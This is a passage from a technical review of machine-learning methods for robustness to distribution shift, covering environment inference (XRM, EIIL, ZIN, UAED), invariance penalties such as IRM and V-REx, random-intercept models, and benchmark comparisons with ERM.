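XRM's lead over human labels comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the averages are 79.5% for XRM and 80.1% for human labels. Group DRO relies on colour when it uses the original Colored MNIST environments, whereas XRM gives it groups in which colour always predicts the wrong label.

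Small differences in the table mean little. Another version of *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) reports 86.1% for XRM and 88.0% for human labels on Waterbirds, reversing the order in the table. The final training method also matters. When Pezeshki and colleagues subsampled the data to equalise the groups instead of using group DRO, XRM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6%, compared with 71.1% for human labels.

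Over the first four datasets in the table, XRM with group DRO averaged 80.4%. Just Train Twice, an earlier method that gives more weight to examples a first model got wrong, averaged 76.2% with group labels in the validation data but 58.9% without them. Bias amplification averaged 79.8%, so XRM is not the only method that works well without those labels.

### Two worlds with the same data

EIIL and XRM both treat the feature that misleads a biased model as the spurious one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show why some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe two worlds that produce exactly the same training data when nobody records the environments:

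| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | Shape | Colour |
| Shape agrees with the label, environments 1 and 2 | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| Colour agrees with the label, environments 1 and 2 | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |
| After pooling: both agree | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| After pooling: only shape agrees | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| After pooling: only colour agrees | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| After pooling: neither agrees | 3.75% | 3.75% |

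In the first world, shape determines the label with some noise, and the label then influences the colour. In the second, colour determines the label, and the label influences the shape. In an equal mix of the environments, shape agrees with the label in 75% of images and colour in 85%, in both worlds. The two agreements are also independent in both worlds, so every combination is as common in one world as in the other.

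A learning method that receives only the pooled images and labels must treat the two worlds alike. Suppose the spurious feature later agrees with the label in only 10% of images. A model that follows colour is right 10% of the time in the first world and 85% in the second, while a model that follows shape is right 75% and 10% of the time. If a model gives the shared answer when the two features agree, and otherwise follows colour in a fixed share of cases and shape in the rest, its accuracy in the worse world is at most 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

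More data would not help, because the two distributions are identical. The recorded environments would settle the question, since only one feature keeps the same accuracy in both.

Lin and colleagues built both worlds from images of digits and obtained these test accuracies (%):

| Method | Environments recorded? | World 1 (shape invariant) | World 2 (colour invariant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
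| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL does well in the first world and very badly in the second because its reference model follows colour in both. XRM has the same limitation. In a similar comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues, XRM with group DRO scored 71% when shape was invariant and 57% when colour was, compared with 37% and 85% for ERM. When they made shape predict the pooled labels better than colour did, XRM still scored 82% when shape was invariant and 40% when colour was. Its success depended on whether the invariant feature was harder to learn, not on which feature predicted the labels better.

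The theorem in *ZIN* extends the argument beyond this example. It shows that for a broad class of processes that could have generated a dataset, another process generates the same inputs and labels but has different invariant features. The theorem allows any process in this class, so an assumption that rules some of them out, such as the independent noise assumption behind the CvM penalty, can make the problem solvable again.

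### Using time, place or other recorded information

Lin and colleagues' own solution, ZIN, uses an extra recorded variable $Z$, such as the time or place of each observation. Nobody needs to know how to divide $Z$ into environments. A function $\rho$ learns to assign examples to $K$ environments from $Z$ alone, and training solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

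Here $\Phi$ produces the features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. The bracket measures how much an environment would gain from having its own classifier. Training chooses $\rho$ to give the split that makes this gain largest, and chooses features that keep the gain small under any split.

Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features, for a model that selects features from a list, if two conditions and some technical assumptions hold. First, $Z$ must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be some division of $Z$ into groups between which that feature's relationship to the label differs. If either condition fails, the method can select the wrong features.

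The first condition explains a risk in EIIL, which assigns each example to an environment separately. Its search could therefore put all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other. Even the correct feature would then look unstable, because the label would no longer depend on it within either environment.

Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data, training on locations outside Africa and testing on Africa, and found that accuracy depended on the choice of $Z$. Accuracy was 66.1% when $Z$ was latitude and longitude, 62.5% when it was climate and 58.3% with ERM. Climate helps predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8%, so a suitable reference model can sometimes make up for the missing information.

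ZIN also did better with more information. In a CelebA task, the label was whether a person was smiling, and the spurious attribute was gender. ZIN did not receive gender, but it could use other recorded attributes, such as whether the person wore glasses. Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one of these attributes, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM scored 47.6%, and IRM with environments based on gender scored 75.0%.

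### Learning a distribution over transformations

Another way to add information is to specify how the data could change. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, create each environment by transforming the training data. A parameter $\gamma$ controls the transformation, for instance the angle of a rotation or how often colour disagrees with the label. The method, UAED, learns a distribution $\Pi_\phi$ over $\gamma$ together with the model:

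$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}\big[R_{e(\gamma)}(\theta)\big]+\eta\,B(\theta;\Pi_\phi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\phi\,\|\,\Pi_0).$$

The balancing penalty $B$ can be the average IRMv1 penalty or the variance of the risks. The last term measures how far the learned distribution has moved from a starting distribution $\Pi_0$.

Matymov and colleagues describe the learned environments as the most informative ones, but their objective minimises the penalty over the distribution as well as the model, whereas EIIL searches for difficult environments. A distribution concentrated on a single value of $\gamma$ would make the variance of the risks zero, so the objective needs its last term to keep the environments diverse. Without that term, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 72.3% to 67.5%.

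These are the worst-case test accuracies (%) with the IRM penalty:

| Dataset | IRM with fixed environments | UAED | What UAED learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 66.8 | 72.3 | Colour disagrees with the label in about 35% of images |
| Rotated MNIST | 65.8 | 94.2 | All five angles about equally often |

On Colored MNIST, IRM had only the usual environments, where colour disagrees with the label in 10% and 20% of images, while UAED could recolour images to reach any proportion. UAED settled on 35%. At that proportion, shape alone matches the label in about 26% of images and colour alone in about 16%, so shape predicts the label better when the two conflict. ERM with enough data from this mixture would also rely on shape. The comparison does not include ERM trained on the learned mixture, so the gain may come from the recolouring rather than the penalty. IRM with hand-picked proportions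 of 20% and 80% reached 72.2% accuracy, almost the same as UAED.

A simpler explanation for the gain on Rotated MNIST is that UAED trained on all five test angles. IRM trained only on 0° and 90°, and failed on 45°, 135° and 180°. The result shows the value of including the right rotations in training, but it is not evidence that the model can handle a kind of change absent from training.

On Colored MNIST, the variance of the loss across environments ended at about $10^{-4}$ with UAED and $10^{-2}$ with IRM. UAED's higher test accuracy is better evidence of robustness than its lower variance, because a method that chooses its own environments can also lower the variance by choosing similar ones.

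On Waterbirds, UAED raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 86.0% to 87.8% with a large network but left it at 78.0% with a smaller one. Matymov and colleagues also used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so these experiments did need group labels. They acknowledge that someone must still choose the family of transformations. Choosing to vary colour, for example, requires already knowing that colour may shift.

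### Estimating uncertainty under a shift

Synthetic environments can also help a model estimate how reliable its predictions are. Slavutsky and Blei make each environment a pair of samples, one standing in for the training set and the other for later data. Their method, VIDS, uses these pairs to learn how uncertainty about the network's weights should depend on new inputs. In one simulation, the noise in $Y$ grew with the input, and the test inputs covered twice the range of the training inputs. VIDS was the only one of four methods to estimate the growing noise correctly. It also had the lowest prediction error, or close to it, on three standard regression datasets where most training data came from one cluster of inputs and most test data from another.

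### What each method assumes

Each way of constructing environments adds something that the pooled inputs and labels do not contain:

| Construction | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Sampling a few classes at a time | Only the mix of classes changes, and the attribute that shifts already varies among the training classes |
| Reweighting by prediction (CvM) | To recover the causal predictor, the noise is independent of its predictions and the orthogonality condition holds |
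| EIIL | The reference model relies mainly on the spurious feature |
| XRM | The spurious feature is easier to learn than the invariant one |
| ZIN | A recorded variable reveals every spurious feature and adds nothing about the label beyond the invariant features |
| UAED | The chosen transformation changes what may shift and leaves the correct label unchanged |
| Sampling examples (VIDS) | Later inputs resemble some part of the training data, and their relationship to the label is stable |

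Inputs and labels alone cannot confirm the assumptions behind EIIL and XRM, but a person can inspect the environments these methods produce. Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no recorded environments. The planes that the twin networks classified correctly were mostly in blue skies and the deer in green landscapes, while the misclassified ones had less typical backgrounds. Anyone can see that the sky is not part of the plane. In a medical dataset, a specialist may be needed to judge whether the feature that separates two inferred environments is an artefact of the scanner or a sign of the disease.

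## When balancing environments helps and when it fails

Balancing may not help even when the environments are well constructed. The penalty can shrink while the network still relies on a spurious feature, or the invariance it is meant to encourage may not exist. A penalty that works as intended may also fail to improve on ERM.

### Environments must vary in what will shift

The assumption that later data will differ in the same direction as the training environments is narrow. Two environments define only one direction of change, no matter how many pixels each image has, and each further environment adds at most one more.

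The distance between environments matters too. A small version of the simulations in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* has one cause and one effect of $Y$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,e^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,1),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,e^2),$$

where the number $e$ defines the environment. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ gives a risk of 1 everywhere, while predicting it from $X_2$ gives a risk of $e^2$. As the two training environments become more alike, the penalties object less and less to $X_2$:

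| Training values of $e$ | Risks using $X_2$ | IRMv1 penalty using $X_2$ | V-REx prefers $X_1$ to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.04, 4 | 16.0 | at any $\beta$ |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.04, 1 | 1.0 | if $\beta>4.2$ |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.04, 0.36 | 0.13 | if $\beta>62.5$ |

IRMv1 should give the effects zero weight, but in the full simulations its mean squared weight on them rose from 0.21 to 0.46 and then 0.69 over the same three pairs.

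Training on two extreme environments does not necessarily make a model robust to the conditions between them. V-REx only reweights existing images, so if the training digits are either upright or rotated by 80°, the model never sees a digit rotated by 40°. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) used ERM to train networks on both upright and strongly rotated digits. At the smallest angles, these networks could do worse than networks trained only on upright digits. Training on strong noise, however, protected against all milder levels of noise. Whether intermediate conditions need their own training data therefore depends on the type of shift.

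### Large networks can make the penalty vanish

If the risks of $m$ environments are non-negative and sum to $\delta$, their variance is at most $\delta^2(m-1)/m^2$. For two environments with a total training loss of 0.01, this bound is 0.000025, so a V-REx penalty with $\beta=100$ adds at most 0.0025 to the objective.

The IRMv1 penalty shrinks as well. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that, in every training environment,

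$$\big|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_e(w\,\Phi)\big|^2\le 2L\delta,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes with $w$. For half the squared error, $L$ is the largest average squared output in any environment. If the outputs are close to ±1 and $\delta=0.01$, each squared gradient is therefore at most about 0.02. On Colored MNIST, the IRMv1 penalty approached zero over the last 50 passes through the data, but test accuracy was lower than with the two extrapolated versions, whose IRMv1 penalties stayed higher.

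Arjovsky and colleagues point out that if the labels can be predicted without error, the best invariant predictor also has zero error in every environment, so zero training loss is not itself a fault. But a large network can reach zero loss in many ways, and training tends to find a simple solution. For linear models, standard training finds the one with the smallest weights. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that this tendency is probably the main reason large models pick up spurious correlations.

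A linear example shows how this can go wrong. Take 100 training examples with labels $y=\pm1$ and three kinds of feature:

- A reliable feature equals $y$ in every example.
- A spurious feature equals $2y$ in 90 examples and $-2y$ in the other 10.
- Each example has a feature of its own, equal to 10 for that example and 0 for all others, which lets the model memorise it.

A weight of 1 on the reliable feature alone fits every label, with a sum of squared weights of 1. The smallest weights that fit every label have a sum of squares of 0.33. These are 0.33 on the reliable feature and 0.22 on the spurious one, with weights on the individual features making up the difference. On new examples, the output is $0.76y$ when the spurious feature agrees with the label and $-0.10y$ when it disagrees, so the model gets every exception wrong.

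All 100 training losses are zero, so the penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and the CvM method are also zero, however we divide the examples into environments. Increasing the penalty weights therefore changes nothing. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves that fitting every training example can rule out invariance.

One remedy is to stop the network from memorising. Strong weight decay did this for group DRO on CelebA, and Yoshida and Slavakis cite earlier work that made IRMv1 effective in large networks by pruning them.

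### Whether held-out data or AUC would help

The differences reappear on held-out data. In the linear example, the squared error on this data is 0.06 when the spurious feature agrees with the label and 1.21 when it disagrees. If the feature disagrees with the label in 5% of one environment and 15% of another, the held-out risks are 0.12 and 0.23.

These held-out risks can help researchers choose between trained models or decide when to stop training. Using them in the penalty is less reliable, because each update then fits the held-out examples too. A large enough network could eventually memorise them, and the penalty would vanish again. Held-out data would only delay the problem unless new examples kept arriving.

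Penalising the AUC does not avoid the problem either. Slavutsky and Benjamini's algorithm computes the contrastive loss and VarAUC from the same training pairs. A large network could map each person in the training set to a separate point, making every AUC 1 and the variance zero, regardless of how it handled new people. Drawing new pairs for each update would not prevent this, because the pairs would still come from the same people. The AUC can reach 1 before the loss reaches zero, since it requires only that the distances be in the right order.

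Verification allows a cleaner holdout, in which some people appear only in the penalty, not in the ordinary loss, though the limit on repeated use would still apply. The networks in the VarAUC experiments were small, with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 units for butterflies, so the results do not show how the penalty behaves in a large network.

### When the environment affects the label

When hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, no representation of the X-ray can in general satisfy IRM's condition. Slavutsky and Blei study this case in their 2026 paper with a simulation that, with all its constants set to 1, reads

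$$c=e+n,\qquad s=e+u,\qquad y=c+e+\varepsilon.$$

Each environment has its own value of $e$, drawn from $N(0,1)$, and $n$, $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent noise with variance 1. The model receives $c$ and $s$. Only $c$ influences $y$, but $s$ helps to reveal $e$, which also influences $y$ directly. Four linear predictors compare as follows:

| Predictor | Risk in environment $e$ | Average risk |
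|---|---|---|
| Cause alone: $c$ | $1+e^2$ | 2.00 |
| Lowest average risk: $\tfrac43c+\tfrac13s$ | $\tfrac{11}{9}+\tfrac19e^2$ | 1.33 |
| Equal risks (strong V-REx): $\tfrac32c+\tfrac12s$ | $1.5$ | 1.50 |
| No IRMv1 penalty: $\tfrac12(c-s)$ | $1.5+4e^2$ | 5.50 |

A very strong IRMv1 penalty leaves only two poor options, the last predictor and the constant zero. V-REx does much better because $c$ and $s$ together contain enough information to cancel the effect of $e$. Its solution has a higher average risk than the best predictor, but a lower risk when $|e|$ exceeds about 1.6. Equal risks can still be possible when a direct effect of $e$ rules out invariance, provided the inputs reveal something about the environment.

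### Averaging over a random intercept

Slavutsky and Blei propose modelling the environment's effect instead of trying to remove it. Their neural random-intercept model predicts

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\gamma_e]=\eta^{-1}\big(\beta^\top f(x)+\gamma_e\big),\qquad \gamma_e\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $f$ is a neural network, $\eta^{-1}$ converts a score into a prediction and the intercept $\gamma_e$ shifts every score in environment $e$. A hospital that diagnoses pneumonia readily would have a high intercept. Training estimates the spread $\sigma$ of the intercepts along with the network. For a new hospital, whose intercept nobody knows, the model averages its predictions over all possible intercepts.

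Suppose a patient's score is 2, which a logistic model turns into a probability of 0.88. With $\sigma=2$, averaging lowers the probability to about 0.77. The predicted diagnosis stays the same, but the model is less confident.

In the simulations, the random-intercept model came closer to the best possible average risk than ERM, IRM and V-REx did. IRM and V-REx used penalties of only 0.01 after the search for settings, so the comparison does not test strong balancing.

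The researchers also predicted whether molecules were active in four laboratory tests, using groups of molecules with the same core structure as environments. They obtained these accuracies (%) on new groups:

| Laboratory test | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CLOvE | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| 686979 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 82.8 |
| 504332 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 66.3 | 72.8 | 86.6 |
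| 686978 | 65.4 | 72.7 | 69.3 | 72.5 | 77.1 |
| Average | 72.6 | 74.1 | 72.1 | 76.7 | 84.3 |

The results in the last column may not reflect better use of the molecules' structure. On 686979 and 504332, the random-intercept model's accuracy was the same in every repetition to three decimal places, as it would be if the model gave every molecule the same label. If 82.8% of the test molecules in 686979 are inactive, giving every molecule an 82.8% probability of being inactive would produce a mean squared error of 0.142, slightly below the model's 0.149. A baseline that ignores the molecules would settle the question, but the comparison does not include one.

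The other methods were also unstable. ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points on 504332, which makes its differences from V-REx hard to interpret.

Slavutsky and Blei also report that the random-intercept model had the highest accuracy on tissue images from new hospitals and came closest to the best possible accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST. In that version, colour affects the label directly, but in every environment the most likely label depends only on whether the digit is odd or even. Accuracy on this dataset therefore measures whether a model avoids being misled by colour, but not whether it benefits from keeping colour information.

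### When invariance is the better goal

Slavutsky and Blei express the choice between an invariant representation $f_{\text{inv}}$ and a random-intercept representation $f_{\text{RI}}$ in terms of information. The term $I(a;b\mid c)$ measures how much $b$ adds to what $c$ already reveals about $a$. The random-intercept representation loses less information about the label when

$$I(y;x\mid e,f_{\text{inv}})-I(y;x\mid e,f_{\text{RI}})\;>\;I(y;e\mid f_{\text{RI}})-I(y;e\mid f_{\text{inv}}).$$

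The left-hand side is the useful information that only the invariant representation discards. The right-hand side is the random-intercept representation's extra dependence on the environment.

Invariance works well when the environment has little direct effect on the label and the inputs reveal the causal features almost completely. If there is no direct effect and some representation is both invariant and optimal for prediction, the most compact optimal representation is also invariant. Invariance is also a natural goal for researchers who want to find stable mechanisms, not just predict well.

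The random-intercept model assumes that new environments come from the same population as the training ones and that each environment shifts all its scores by a constant. It would therefore not capture a hospital that gives more weight to one symptom than other hospitals do.

Synthetic environments made by reweighting a single dataset by its inputs cannot reveal direct effects, because $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in all of them.

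### Comparison with well-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced the DomainBed collection in 2020 to compare methods under the same conditions, and found that none reliably outperformed ERM. Krueger and colleagues then tested V-REx on four of its datasets, choosing models with validation data from the training environments only. They report these accuracies (%), with the ERM and IRM figures taken from the original comparison:

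| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Average | 70.7 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

Such benchmarks usually test one strength of each shift. Li and colleagues instead added noise to handwritten digits at ten increasing levels. They trained on clean digits and the lowest noise level, using ERM and more than 20 other methods. For each method, the table gives the average accuracy (%) of the three models, out of 20, that did best at level 4:

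| Method | Small network: level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50: level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| IRM | 78.7 | 57.6 | 38.0 | 95.7 | 82.4 | 56.6 |
| V-REx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| Group DRO | 74.0 | 50.3 | 29.9 | 82.4 | 53.1 | 30.5 |

With the small network, V-REx beat ERM by 12 points at level 4 and by 27 at levels 5 and 6. With ResNet-50, which has about 70 times as many parameters, V-REx trailed ERM by 33 points at level 4 and 52 at level 5. A vanishing penalty cannot explain this reversal, because V-REx would then perform like ERM. The experiment does not identify the cause, but the 20 combinations of settings tried may have included few that suited V-REx on the larger network.

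Performance was also sensitive to small changes in the shift. With the small network, one more level of noise lowered ERM's score by 30 points and V-REx's by 16. An advantage measured at one strength of shift, or with one network, is therefore weak evidence of an advantage at another strength or with another network. The same caution applies to VarAUC. When Slavutsky and Benjamini changed the mix of classes between training and testing, it significantly outperformed ERM on images of both butterflies and faces, but each experiment used one network.

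### Concept directions in language models

Another comparison uses the internal activations of language models. Karlekar and colleagues tested whether probes could recognise singular and plural subjects, and also trained them to recognise harmful requests and toxic statements.

For harmful requests, the environments were direct prompts and adversarial ones, which disguise a request through role-play or hypotheticals. In training, 95% of harmful prompts were adversarial and 95% of harmless ones were direct, and the test reversed these proportions. For toxicity, the environments were the eight social groups that the statements described. Statements about LGBTQ people made up 65% of the training data, and a different group was the most common in each test.

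The comparison covers ten combinations of task, model and layer. CARE, the researchers' own method, learns a direction shared by all environments and a separate correction for each one. These are average accuracies (%) after the shift, using only the shared direction for CARE:

| Task | Combinations | Logistic regression | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural subject | 4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 14.1 | 78.8 |
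| Harmful request | 3 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 40.3 | 38.5 | 59.2 |
| Toxic statement | 3 | 64.9 | 61.6 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 69.7 |

The ERM baseline is logistic regression on the pooled data. Over the ten combinations, V-REx scored 1.4 points above this baseline, while IRM scored 1.4 points below it and group DRO 2.0 points below. The harmful-request task had the same weakness as the subject task, because its misleading feature, the type of prompt, was equally useful in both environments.

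Tuning may have added to the problem. The validation data had the same mix as the training data, so models that relied on the misleading feature also scored well in validation. For GPT-2 on the subject task, the V-REx penalty selected using validation data was the weakest of the four candidates.

A further test used artificial concepts with real activations as noise. When both environments shared one concept direction, balancing had almost nothing to add, since logistic regression already reached 99.7% on reversed data and V-REx reached 99.9%. When the environments had conflicting directions, there was no good single direction to find, and logistic regression scored 54.1%, V-REx 57.7% and IRM 36.3%. CARE with a V-REx penalty reached 96.4%, but it required knowing which environment each test example came from.

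CARE's large gains are not clear evidence that comparing environments helps, either. Karlekar and colleagues retrained it on the subject task after randomly flipping some environment labels. With half flipped, the labels carried no information about sentence type. Yet the shared direction still scored at least 72% on reversed data with Ministral, compared with 77.6% using correct labels, and at least 83% with GPT-2. The researchers see this as evidence that the shared direction is stable. It also suggests that most of the gain on this task comes from another part of the method, such as fixing the length of the learned direction.

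### Conditions for each method

Entries marked "inferred" follow from how a method works, without a direct test or proof.

| Condition | IRM | V-REx | VarAUC | CvM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments are nearly alike | Errors grow | Needs a much stronger penalty (inferred) | Little variance to penalise (inferred) | Builds its own environments, but has no effect if the data are jointly Gaussian |
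| Network fits all training data | Penalty vanishes | Penalty vanishes | Penalty vanishes (inferred) | Penalty vanishes (inferred) |
| Spurious feature is equally useful in every environment | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Misses it (inferred) | Can detect it if errors vary with the prediction |
| Environment affects the label directly | No invariant representation in general | Can equalise risks if the inputs reveal the effect (inferred) | Does not arise if "same class" keeps its meaning (inferred) | Cannot learn the effect from one reweighted dataset (inferred) |
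| Noise differs between environments | Can still find the causes | Penalises the causal predictor | Penalises the noisier group (inferred) | Penalises the causal predictor if noise varies with its predictions (inferred) |
| Only the mix of inputs or classes changes | No expected gain | Can help | Helped with new mixes of classes | Protects against reweighting by its own predictions |
| Compared with well-tuned ERM | No reliable gain | No reliable gain, and results depend on the network | Better on two image datasets | Better on gene data, with settings chosen on test data |
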